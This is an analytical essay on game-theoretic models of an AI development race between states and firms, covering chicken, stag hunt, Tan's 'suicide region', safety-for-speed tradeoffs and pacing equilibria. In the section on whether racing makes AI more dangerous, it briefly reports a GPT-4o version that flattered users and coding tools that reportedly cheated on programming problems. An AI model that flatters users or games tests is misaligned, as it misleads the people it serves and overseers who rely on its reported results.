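In the moratorium paper, a second racer adds only a little risk. For two equal states with little technological uncertainty, the chance of catastrophe is about 12 per cent with one racer and 15 per cent with two. Under the paper's formulas, the race is not a game of chicken at any positive cost of catastrophe. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, with a model in which waiting does not lower the chance of disaster.

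To derive the missing condition, let the risk in the LessWrong model be *q*₁ with one racer and *q*₂ with two. Chicken needs T > R > S > P. The first inequality holds if racing alone is fairly safe:

*q*₁ < *W*/(*W* + *D*)

R is always greater than S. The last inequality requires

−(1 − *q*₁)*W* − *q*₁*D* > −*q*₂*D*

and rearranging gives

*q*₂ > *q*₁ + (1 − *q*₁)*W*/*D*

With *W* = 1, *D* = 9 and a 5 per cent risk from one racer, the race is chicken only if the risk from two exceeds about 15.6 per cent. The table compares one such case, where the risk is 25 per cent, with three others. The risks in all four are invented.

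| Risk with one racer | Risk with two | Race alone (T) | Both restrain (R) | Yield alone (S) | Both race (P) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.4 | −0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 15% | −0.5 | 0 | −2.2 | −1.35 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 25% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.4 | −2.25 | Chicken |
| 15% | 35% | −0.5 | 0 | −2.2 | −3.15 | Neither side wants to race |

An AI race gives either side something to bargain with only if the rivalry itself makes both projects more dangerous. If two projects each carried an independent 5 per cent risk, the total risk would be 9.75 per cent, but the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

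There are reasons to expect a race to increase the risk of disaster. Rendall and colleagues point out that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. They argue that a race would also promote secrecy, make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and encourage programmers to loosen restraints. A state with no close rival could afford more testing, so its risk could be much lower than that of either state in a close race.

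But Rendall and colleagues also warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome. If one reckless project is enough to cause a disaster, a second may add little risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a similar argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that if a rival is already racing, joining in adds only slightly to the existing danger while greatly reducing the rival's chance of a decisive strategic advantage. Anyone who accepts this argument has no reason to yield. Whether brinkmanship with AI could work therefore depends heavily on how much danger a second racer adds, which these models assume rather than estimate.

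### What a coercer could win in each game

Whether a rival believes the coercer's threat to keep racing, or its promise to slow down, depends on the game.

In the prisoner's dilemma in the table, the coercer's threat to race is easy to believe because it would race anyway, but its promise to stop is hard to believe. Both states would gain 0.45 by stopping together, so the rival would willingly make some concession for a joint halt. Once the rival had stopped, though, the coercer could get 0.5 by racing alone and nothing by keeping its word. The rival can foresee this, so it will keep racing. A state in this position has little to bargain with unless inspections or the prospect of future punishment can hold it to its promise.

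In the stag hunt, the promise to stop is believable, because the coercer prefers joint restraint to racing alone at a 15 per cent risk. The rival also wants to avoid a joint race, which is worth −1.35, so the coercer might demand a concession, such as the lifting of export controls, in return for a joint pause. But the threat to race is weak, because if the rival paused without conceding anything, the coercer would do better to pause as well. The rival will take that chance only if it is at least 63 per cent sure that the coercer will show restraint. The coercer can therefore win a concession only because the rival doubts its intentions, and those same doubts could make the rival refuse to pause at all.

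Two sides that would each stop if the other did may still race for some time if neither can see clearly what the other is doing. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, the firms modelled in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they cannot monitor each other perfectly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to quit first. This resembles Powell's auction, although the firms make no demands of each other.

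Only in chicken can a coercer win a one-sided concession, because a state that is certain its rival will race does better to yield (−1.4) than to race (−2.25). With these payoffs, each state should race only if it is more than 63 per cent sure that the other will yield. Confidence that a rival will hold back is therefore a reason to race in chicken, but a reason to hold back in the stag hunt. A government that announces a pause to calm its rival may end the race in the stag hunt, but in chicken the rival may keep racing and win.

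The winner in chicken also has no reason to slow down afterwards, because racing alone is worth 0.5 to it and joint restraint is worth 0. The state that yielded has cut the risk of disaster from 25 to 5 per cent, but it still faces the remaining 5 per cent and will probably lose the race. The coercer can therefore win the race by making its rival yield, but the promise in "limit your project and we will slow ours" is hard to believe in chicken too.

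### Leverage for the weaker state

When the states are unequal, the weaker one may have more to bargain with. Suppose, in the moratorium paper's model, that the stronger state would win 88 per cent of the time whether both paused or both raced, that the race is winner-takes-all, and that catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. With little technological uncertainty, these values put the states in the Subversion world, and the formulas give the following payoffs.

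| | Stronger state | Weaker state |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Only the weaker state races | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Both race | 0.45 | −0.20 |

If the weaker state races, the stronger one still does better to pause, because it has a good chance of winning safely. But the weaker state's racing lowers the stronger state's payoff by 0.37 compared with a joint pause, while stopping would lower the weaker state's own payoff by only 0.09. Both would be better off if the weaker state stopped in return for a concession that it values at more than 0.09 and that lowers the stronger state's payoff by less than 0.37.

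The weaker state does not have to bluff to get such a concession, since racing is its best choice without one. But it would be tempted to accept the concession and race anyway, so the stronger state would want to deliver it in stages that it could halt. Advanced chips would be awkward to offer because deliveries already made would have narrowed the stronger state's lead, even if it cut off future ones. The bargain would be brinkmanship only if the weaker state had started or sped up its race to extract the concession.

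### Two governments, two games

All of these calculations assume that both governments see the same payoffs, which Abraham and colleagues name as a limitation of their model. Governments could easily disagree about the payoffs even if they agreed on the risk. At a 5 per cent risk, a government that considers disaster nine times as bad as winning is good sees a prisoner's dilemma. One that considers disaster 30 times as bad sees a stag hunt, because for that government the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a risk of about 3.2 per cent.

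Officials who care mainly about relative power will tend to see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes their view by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The paper treats strategic defeat as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a future one. Any country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both countries reduce safety work to the minimum. The measure has no term for a shared disaster, so the result would be the same however high the risk of one.

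An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that for governments that would rather face shared destruction than lose their sovereignty, mutual destruction is a baseline condition and no longer a deterrent. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might likewise tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Grace (2026) disputes such officials' premise in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that going fast is not clearly good for a country even from a purely selfish standpoint.

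Fear of losing does not affect the switch between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but it strongly affects whether a state will yield in chicken. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that the risk is 5 per cent with one racer and 25 per cent with two. State A thinks losing is as bad as winning is good, while State B thinks losing is three times as bad. For State B, yielding is worth −3.3 and a joint race −3, so it would rather race. It would prefer to yield only if the risk from two racers exceeded about 29 per cent.

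So State A is playing chicken, while State B is playing a prisoner's dilemma. If State A understands this, it yields, and State B wins without making a threat. If State A wrongly believes that State B shares its view, it may keep racing because it expects State B to yield, and both then face the 25 per cent risk. State A could easily make that mistake, because a state that was only bluffing would make the same claims as State B.

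An attempt at coercion could also backfire. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing changes how a state's opponent sees its incentives and makes that opponent more likely to conclude, wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible. A government might speed up to show how dangerous the race has become, hoping that its rival will want to stop. The rival might instead take this as proof that the government will never stop, and race harder.

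## Does a worse possible disaster slow the race?

A worse possible disaster slows the race in some models but not in others. In a stag hunt, it makes states more cautious because each needs less confidence in the other's restraint before holding back itself. One recent model implies that once a race is under way, the size of the disaster has no effect on when a state deploys its AI. In another, where rivals can see each other's speed and adjust their own, greater danger can hold both back. These two models differ mainly in what happens when one side waits. Waiting makes both sides safer if the rival may hold back too, but if the rival goes ahead regardless, the disaster is as likely as before.

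### How rivals trade safety for speed

Competitors can create a serious risk that none of them wants by giving up a little safety at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

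Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the cut also makes the AI more dangerous in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = μ/(*en*)

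or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster), each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and their enmity falls to 0.5, both take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues did not vary how bad the disaster was, but their formula implies that a worse disaster has the same effect as lower enmity. They fix a safe win at 1 and disaster at 0, so a worse disaster shrinks the difference between winning and losing on that scale. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these values give an enmity of 2/10, or 0.2. If disaster is worth −19 instead, enmity is 0.1. With two teams and μ = 0.2, the probability of disaster then falls from 50 per cent to zero. Fear of disaster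 restrains these teams because each decides how safe its own project is.

### Tan's "suicide region"

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which appeared in December 2025 and which he revised in May 2026, removes that restraint. Two states are each able to deploy an AGI worth *V*. The one that deploys first is the leader and pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and the follower then gets a share *S* of its value (here *S* is a share and not the payoff from yielding alone). With probability 1 − π it is misaligned, and each state suffers a disaster that costs it *D*. The payoffs are:

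- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The disaster term, −(1 − π)*D*, is the same in both. A state deciding whether to lead or follow can therefore ignore it, and it does better to lead once

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

Tan calls this value the preemption threshold. It exists only if the follower gets less than half the value. The leader's own expected payoff is positive only above a different value, the survival threshold:

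*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In this range, a state deploys an AGI that it expects to leave it worse off, because it expects to lose even more by coming second. The table shows a winner-takes-all race (*S* = 0) with *I* = 1 and π = 0.5.

| | *D* = 10 | *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold | 2 | 2 |
| Survival threshold | 12 | 102 |
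| Leader's payoff if *V* = 5 | −3.5 | −48.5 |
| Follower's payoff if *V* = 5 | −5 | −50 |

If *V* is 5, deploying is 1.5 better than following in both columns, although the state's expected loss is almost fourteen times as large in the second. This can happen even if one state fears the disaster more than the other, because each compares leading with following using its own value of *D*, which cancels out of the comparison whatever its size.

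The Lowy Institute article makes the same argument for a policy audience. It describes Washington and Beijing as already trapped in the suicide region, both aware that the technology is unsafe but more afraid of the other side getting it first. Tan's paper also places the current race there, with a dot on a diagram, but gives no estimates of *V*, *D* or π to support the placement.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

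### Why nuclear deterrence comes out differently

Tan compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff in which either side could retaliate after an attack. A state that waits in the standoff keeps the status quo, which is worth about zero. If π is now the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, striking pays only when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

With the same numbers as before, a first strike would have to be worth 12 if the loss from nuclear war is 10, and 102 if the loss is 100. More destructive arsenals therefore make a first strike less attractive, as deterrence theory predicts.

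This formula is identical to the survival threshold in a winner-takes-all AI race. Between the two cases, Tan changes only the value of waiting. A state that waits gets 0 in the nuclear standoff, because its rival then has no reason to strike, but −(1 − π)*D* in the AI race, because its rival deploys and exposes both to the disaster.

### Two corrections to the algebra

The width of the suicide region, 10 or 100 in the table, is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold. Tan subtracts them the other way round, which gives a negative number, and then drops the minus sign when he differentiates. He is still right that the region widens as the disaster gets worse. Each extra unit of *D* adds (1 − π)/((1 − *S*)π) to the width, which is 1 in the example.

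The other mistake matters more. Tan's condition for the region to exist contains *V*, although he derives it by comparing two thresholds that do not depend on *V*. Solving the inequality correctly gives

*D* > *SI* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π))

In a winner-takes-all race the right-hand side is zero, so any disaster creates a suicide region, as he claims. But if the follower gets 40 per cent of the value, *D* must be more than 4 to create one. When *D* is 4, both thresholds equal 10. When *D* is 2, the survival threshold is about 6.7 and the preemption threshold is still 10, so fear of the rival never pushes a state to deploy at an expected loss. A state that expects a decent share after losing can therefore be careful, at least when the possible disaster is moderate.

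### If waiting can mean that nobody deploys

Tan's central result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys. To test it, let *k* be the probability that the rival deploys if a state waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. In a winner-takes-all race, waiting is worth −*k*(1 − π)*D*, so a state should deploy only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *k*)(1 − π)*D*) / π

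The disaster term disappears only when *k* is exactly 1. With *I* = 1 and π = 0.5 again, the thresholds are:

| Chance that the rival deploys if a state waits | *D* = 10 | *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 7 | 52 |
| 0% | 12 | 102 |

The bottom row represents the nuclear standoff. When the harm from a disaster, *D*, is 100, even a one-in-ten chance that the rival will also wait raises the threshold from 2 to 12. If *V* is 5, a state should wait if it is more than 30 per cent sure that its rival will wait when *D* is 10, and more than 3 per cent sure when *D* is 100. A worse disaster therefore makes waiting more attractive, unless the state is certain that its rival will deploy.

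If waiting can mean that nobody deploys, the suicide region is a stag hunt, and Tan's result describes only its bad outcome. Tan defends the result by saying that his model concerns a race that has already started, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. That may be a fair description of how some officials think, but whether a rival would really deploy an AGI when it expected to lose by doing so depends on the rival, and the model only assumes the answer.

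Tan comes close to conceding this when he discusses verification. If monitoring reliably showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, he writes, the leader could ignore the preemption threshold and wait until deployment was worth the risk. But he expects this patience to end as the rival gets closer to deploying. A state that saw its opponent about to deploy might rush out its own unfinished system in self-defence.

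Waiting could also help if it only delayed deployment. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time τ according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. Doubling the research time that gave π = 0.5 would raise it to 0.75. If one state's waiting led its rival to take that extra time, the expected loss from a disaster costing 100 would fall from 50 to 25, and deploying immediately would be worthwhile only if *V* exceeded 52. The thresholds omit this benefit because they compare leading and following at a single moment. Tan describes the race as a continuous-time game in which *V* changes randomly, but he leaves calculating the value of the option to wait to future research.

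### Believing yourself the safer side

A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to deploy first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and calculates it as *D* multiplied by the difference between the two states' probabilities of alignment. He attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified racing by saying it would be dangerous to leave AI to others.

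A worse possible disaster can speed up the race when a state thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose the state gives its own AGI a 50 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's a 45 per cent chance. In the winner-takes-all example, its preemption threshold falls from 2 to 1 if the disaster causes a loss of 10, and to −8 if the loss is 100. At −8, the state would deploy an AGI of no value just to stop its rival from deploying a slightly more dangerous one.

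Each state may believe it is the safer one, but they can't both be right. The premium can also discourage deployment. A state that thought its rival was five percentage points safer would not deploy until *V* reached 12 if the disaster meant a loss of 100. Again, the reasoning holds only if the state is confident that its rival will deploy. If it is possible that neither will deploy, the state with a 50 per cent risk of disaster must weigh a small improvement in safety against the chance of avoiding the risk altogether. A worse disaster then makes it more eager to deploy only if it is more than about 91 per cent sure that its rival would otherwise go ahead.

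### Would a warning shot change anything?

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would have little effect on the race, though some people expect such a "warning shot" to frighten governments into cooperating. His example is an AI system that cuts off power to hospitals to balance the load on an electricity grid. Such an event might convince both states that a full disaster would be worse than they had thought, but the severity of a disaster, *D*, does not appear in the preemption threshold. If each state believed it was the safer one, the shock would make both hurry. Tan makes an exception for an event severe enough to bring about new rules that change the payoffs.

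His prediction is based only on what states would learn about the size of a disaster. After a serious accident, they would probably also learn that their AI is harder to control than they had assumed, which would lower their estimate of π. This matters even in Tan's model, because getting AGI first is less valuable if the AGI is unlikely to work. If both states cut their estimate of π from 0.5 to 0.25, the preemption threshold doubles from 2 to 4. An accident could also make each state more confident that the other will hold back. At *D* = 100, a small change in that confidence moves the threshold further than any plausible change in the cost of deployment. The effect could be the opposite if a state responded to the accident by hiding its work.

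### Making the leader pay, or share

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. He judges them against what he calls a social planner, who would count both states' losses and so would deploy only if

*V* > (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*) / π

With *D* = 10, the planner's threshold is 22, compared with 12 for a single state's survival threshold. Even a state that deployed only when it expected to gain would therefore deploy earlier than is best for the two states together.

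Under the liability proposal, a state would post collateral before deploying and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader loses collateral, so the collateral term does not cancel. In the winner-takes-all case, collateral *C* raises the preemption threshold to (*I* + (1 − π)*C*)/π. If the disaster loss *D* is 10, collateral of 10 raises the threshold to 12, enough to reach the original survival threshold, and collateral of 20 raises it to the planner's 22. Tan therefore recommends collateral of twice *D*.

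In the formula, the leader loses the collateral only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned, but Tan says the leader would forfeit it for any uncertified deployment, whatever happened afterwards. If the formula followed that rule, collateral of 10 would be enough to reach 22. Tan admits that nobody could post collateral on the scale of global ruin, and thinks the scheme would work best for disasters that people could survive. He argues that smaller amounts would still help, because any collateral raises the threshold. Great powers would also have to find someone to hold the money, since his model assumes a regulator with authority over both of them.

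The alternative is to guarantee the loser a share of the winnings, through a treaty version of what AI researchers call a windfall clause. The share that raises the preemption threshold to the planner's is

*S*\* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)

This is about 45 per cent when *D* is 10 and 49.5 per cent when *D* is 100. The corrected condition for the suicide region gives the same shares, so the region disappears just as the states begin to behave as the planner would want. But the worse the possible disaster, the closer the treaty has to come to an equal split. The treaty would also rely on a promise by a state that, in Tan's account, would by then dominate its rival completely. If the follower doubts that promise, it will act as though *S* were still zero.

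### When each side's speed adds to the danger

In Tan's model, states make a single choice about a finished AGI, but much of the danger may build up gradually during development. Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three AI labs competing for a commercial prize. If any lab loses control of its AI, all three lose everything. This shared risk gives each lab some reason to slow down, because doing so reduces its own contribution to the danger. But each lab produces only a third of the danger, so it takes only a third into account when it considers going faster.

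In Gan's illustrative calculations, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe on the way. If all the labs followed a rule that maximized their joint payoff, the period would lengthen to 69 months and the probability would fall to about 6 per cent. A lab that adopted the slower pace alone would achieve much less and would be tempted to speed up again. Most of the model's inputs are assumptions, including the 75 per cent, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

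The labs in this model respond to danger, but too little. Suppose every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent. The labs would then raise the share they spend on making their AI more capable from 50 to 75 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 per cent. They speed up because the work has become safer, which means the original danger had been holding them back.

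### When danger makes both sides slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let rivals respond to each other more freely. At every moment, each of two firms sees what the other has done and chooses how fast to develop AI, from a speed of 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow the further that firm gets above the threshold.

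A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The firm discounts future profits at rate *r*. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour that start with both firms level at the safety threshold. In joint racing, both develop at full speed forever. In joint pacing, both stay exactly on the threshold by developing at speed *g*.

Relative to current profits, joint pacing is worth

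1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

The value of joint racing depends on how the risk grows. To keep the comparison simple, Fudenberg and Koh define an effective hazard *h*, the constant rate of disaster that would make the race worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing risk. Joint racing is then worth

1 / (*r* − (α − β) + *h*)

Pacing pays at least as well as racing if its denominator is no larger, which requires

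*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is how much faster profits grow in a race than at the safe pace. Restraint is worthwhile once the risk of disaster is at least as large as this extra growth.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the lower cutoff at 0.5 and the higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, at 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. The table adds a lower and a higher hazard for comparison.

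| Effective hazard | Joint racing is worth | Joint pacing is worth | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.4 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.4 | Pacing |

At the lowest risk, either firm would abandon joint pacing, because it could guarantee itself at least 0.435 by racing. At 0.9, both would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Suppose a firm on the safety threshold has a small lead of 0.1 over its rival. If the rival will pace after catching up, the leader does well to slow down and wait. If the rival will keep racing regardless, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately, because the leader would lose its advantage and get only a short spell of safety in return. Above the higher cutoff, that spell of safety is worth more than the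 lost lead, so a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that never does, and racing at full speed in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium.

Waiting reduces the danger in this model because the more advanced firm alone determines the risk. When the leader slows down, everyone is safer until its rival overtakes it, and the rival has its own reasons not to cross the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm can therefore pause and rely partly on its rival's self-interest for protection. Tan draws the opposite lesson from a shared disaster because, in his model, the follower cannot affect the risk and the leader has already decided to take it.

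At intermediate levels of risk, the danger of a race can enforce restraint. Like the countries in the RAND model, each firm can threaten to race permanently if the other stops pacing. This threat can sustain pacing as long as the hazard never rises above the higher cutoff, and it is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. The shared risk deters both firms from racing, but neither wins a concession from it.

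The model varies how likely a disaster is and not how bad, since the firms lose their future profits and nothing else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took some of society's losses into account. A small extension of their case shows by how much. Suppose the risk above the threshold is constant and a disaster also costs each firm *K* times its current profit flow. Joint racing is then worth (1 − *hK*)/(2 + *h*), and pacing matches or beats it once

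*h* ≥ 0.2 / (0.4 + *K*)

This gives the original cutoff of 0.5 when *K* = 0, but the cutoff falls to 0.1 when *K* = 1.6. Firms with more to lose would therefore prefer joint pacing at a fifth of the original risk level.

However, restraint may come too late. AI that is already too capable for the state of safety research remains dangerous during a pause. If the constant hazard is 0.9, two firms that are level with each other should stop and let safety catch up only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold. At full speed, they would pass that point after about 0.12 units of time. Beyond it, they prefer to keep racing because they expect too much risk and lost growth while they wait.

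### Hidden capabilities

A firm can only respond to what it sees, and AI companies often have more capable systems than the ones they release. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which a new system becomes visible, and starts to produce profits and risk, only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can race for that whole period before its rival finds out. The rival cannot then close the gap, because both firms are developing at full speed.

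With the same values and a constant hazard of 0.9, joint pacing survives only if cheating is detected within about 0.61 units of time. A firm that cheated for that long would gain a lead of about 0.3 and earn about 36 per cent more than in a level race. If the hazard is 0.6, the longest tolerable delay is only about 0.09. Pacing can therefore survive longer delays in detection when the race is more dangerous. It survives any delay once the effective hazard reaches the higher cutoff, but below the lower cutoff it fails even if cheating is detected immediately.

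Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the probability of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows its own, and 42 per cent if both know everything. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot react later. A team that learns a rival is close behind therefore has a reason to cut corners, but it cannot respond if that rival slows down. Transparency is likely to help states that can still adjust their speed, but it may hurt in a final sprint, as Tan also fears.

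Openness between rivals can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that cannot restart once they stop and that suspect their rival may never stop. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. If it is high, two rational firms will almost certainly stop. In between, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. At this middle level of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

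### From firms to states

Real people may give less weight to the level of risk than any of these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback on winning or tying the race, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

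Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. Tan's cancelling term cannot explain this, because the risk was private and playing safe did protect a player. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had, and those who were behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. This suggests that a rival's behaviour can matter more than the danger. But the findings about opponents and position come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. The experiment also varied the probability of a setback rather than its severity, and its participants were not responsible for anyone's survival.

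Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximizing firms and suggest only in a footnote that their results might apply to the United States and China. Governments may care more about relative power. In the model, that would mean a rival's progress hurts a state almost as much as its own progress helps. If β is 1.9 instead of 1, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while the higher one stays at 1. Two such states would gain almost nothing by racing side by side, so they would prefer joint pacing even at a low risk. But racing would remain a stable outcome across most of the same range, and each state would still need a reason to expect the other to slow down.

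The firms can also deter cheating in a way that states might not be able to. A firm that falls behind still earns profits and can keep racing, so it can always threaten to punish a cheat. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could disable its rival's AI project, and the rival could then no longer threaten to race. The closer a state believes it is to such an advantage, the less it has to fear from breaking an understanding to go slowly, and the more its situation resembles the one Tan describes.

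## Could a government make such a threat believable?

Schelling's black box makes coercion look easy. The wheel has known odds, the rival can watch it spin, the owner decides whether it spins at all, and it stops once the rival complies. An AI project has none of these features by design. For a threat to keep racing to win concessions, five conditions have to hold:

1. Racing really raises the risk of disaster.
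2. The rival believes in the risk and can see it rise.
3. The coercer controls the pace.
4. The danger falls if the rival complies.
5. The coercer seems readier than the rival to bear the danger.

There is fairly good evidence for the first. The second and fourth are the hardest to meet.

### Does racing make AI more dangerous?

Two essays in the 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND disagree about where the danger comes from. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, blames the rivalry itself. He argues that competitors cut corners because safe AI is hard to build and being first is an advantage. As evidence, he notes that by 2025 companies' reports on new models typically described external safety tests lasting days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held finished models back for many months. Brundage granted that better-organized testing could explain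 part of the change. But if better testing were the whole explanation, companies should have been fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to roll back a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and widely available coding tools reportedly cheated on programming problems.

These faults were far less serious than a shared disaster, and they arose from competition between companies. Judging by them, a race between governments would probably erode safety work too, but they don't show how much danger a second racer would add, which a coercer needs to know.

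In the other essay, the political scientist Sarah Kreps is more worried about the unclear period before AGI arrives. Governments in that period cannot tell what their rivals can do or what would provoke them, so they assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster progress, which would shorten the period, might make the world more stable if rivals could also follow each other's progress. She also expects AGI to help in a crisis, for example by simulating how a blockade might escalate before a leader orders one.

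Part of this disagreement is about timing. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves room for many misunderstandings. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, which leaves little time to agree on safety standards. Kreps's case for speed also depends on moderate transparency. She concedes that a government could lose out to a secretive rival if it opened up alone, and a close race would make secrecy more tempting. Her argument is therefore weakest for the kind of race that a coercer would run.

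If Brundage is right, a government that speeds up creates the real danger that brinkmanship needs. Kreps's argument implies that much of what it creates is instead confusion about capabilities. Confusion can start a war, but a rival can't learn from it what to concede or whether conceding would help. A government that fully accepted Kreps's argument might even welcome a faster race.

The extra danger also depends on how far the technology has developed. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model by Armstrong and colleagues in which competitors trade safety for speed. As before, a state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety level, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. In the older model the better performer always won. Here luck matters too, and State 1 wins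 a two-state race with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. If *m* is 1, a side with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time, and if *m* is 10, it wins 88 per cent of the time. Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners then does more to raise the chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the bomb looked achievable. The United States spent heavily to get it first, and later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Similarly, a threat to cut corners would be hard to believe early in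 a race, because the state would gain little by carrying it out. Later the threat would be easier to believe, but the rival would have less time to comply.

### A danger the rival has to recognize

A rival weighs its critical risk against the risk it perceives, which may be far from the real one. Suppose it would concede rather than face more than a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If the race carries a 15 per cent risk but the rival thinks the risk is 1 per cent, it will hold out. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Experts also disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, so a sceptical government could find plenty of experts who were less worried.

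A government that doubts anyone will lose control of an AI will still react to a rival's acceleration, but it will see the acceleration as a bid for dominance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the fear that the United States would use a decisive lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival, which it calls "trampling". Governments can have this fear without expecting a loss of control, and even while it is unclear whether such a lead is technically possible.

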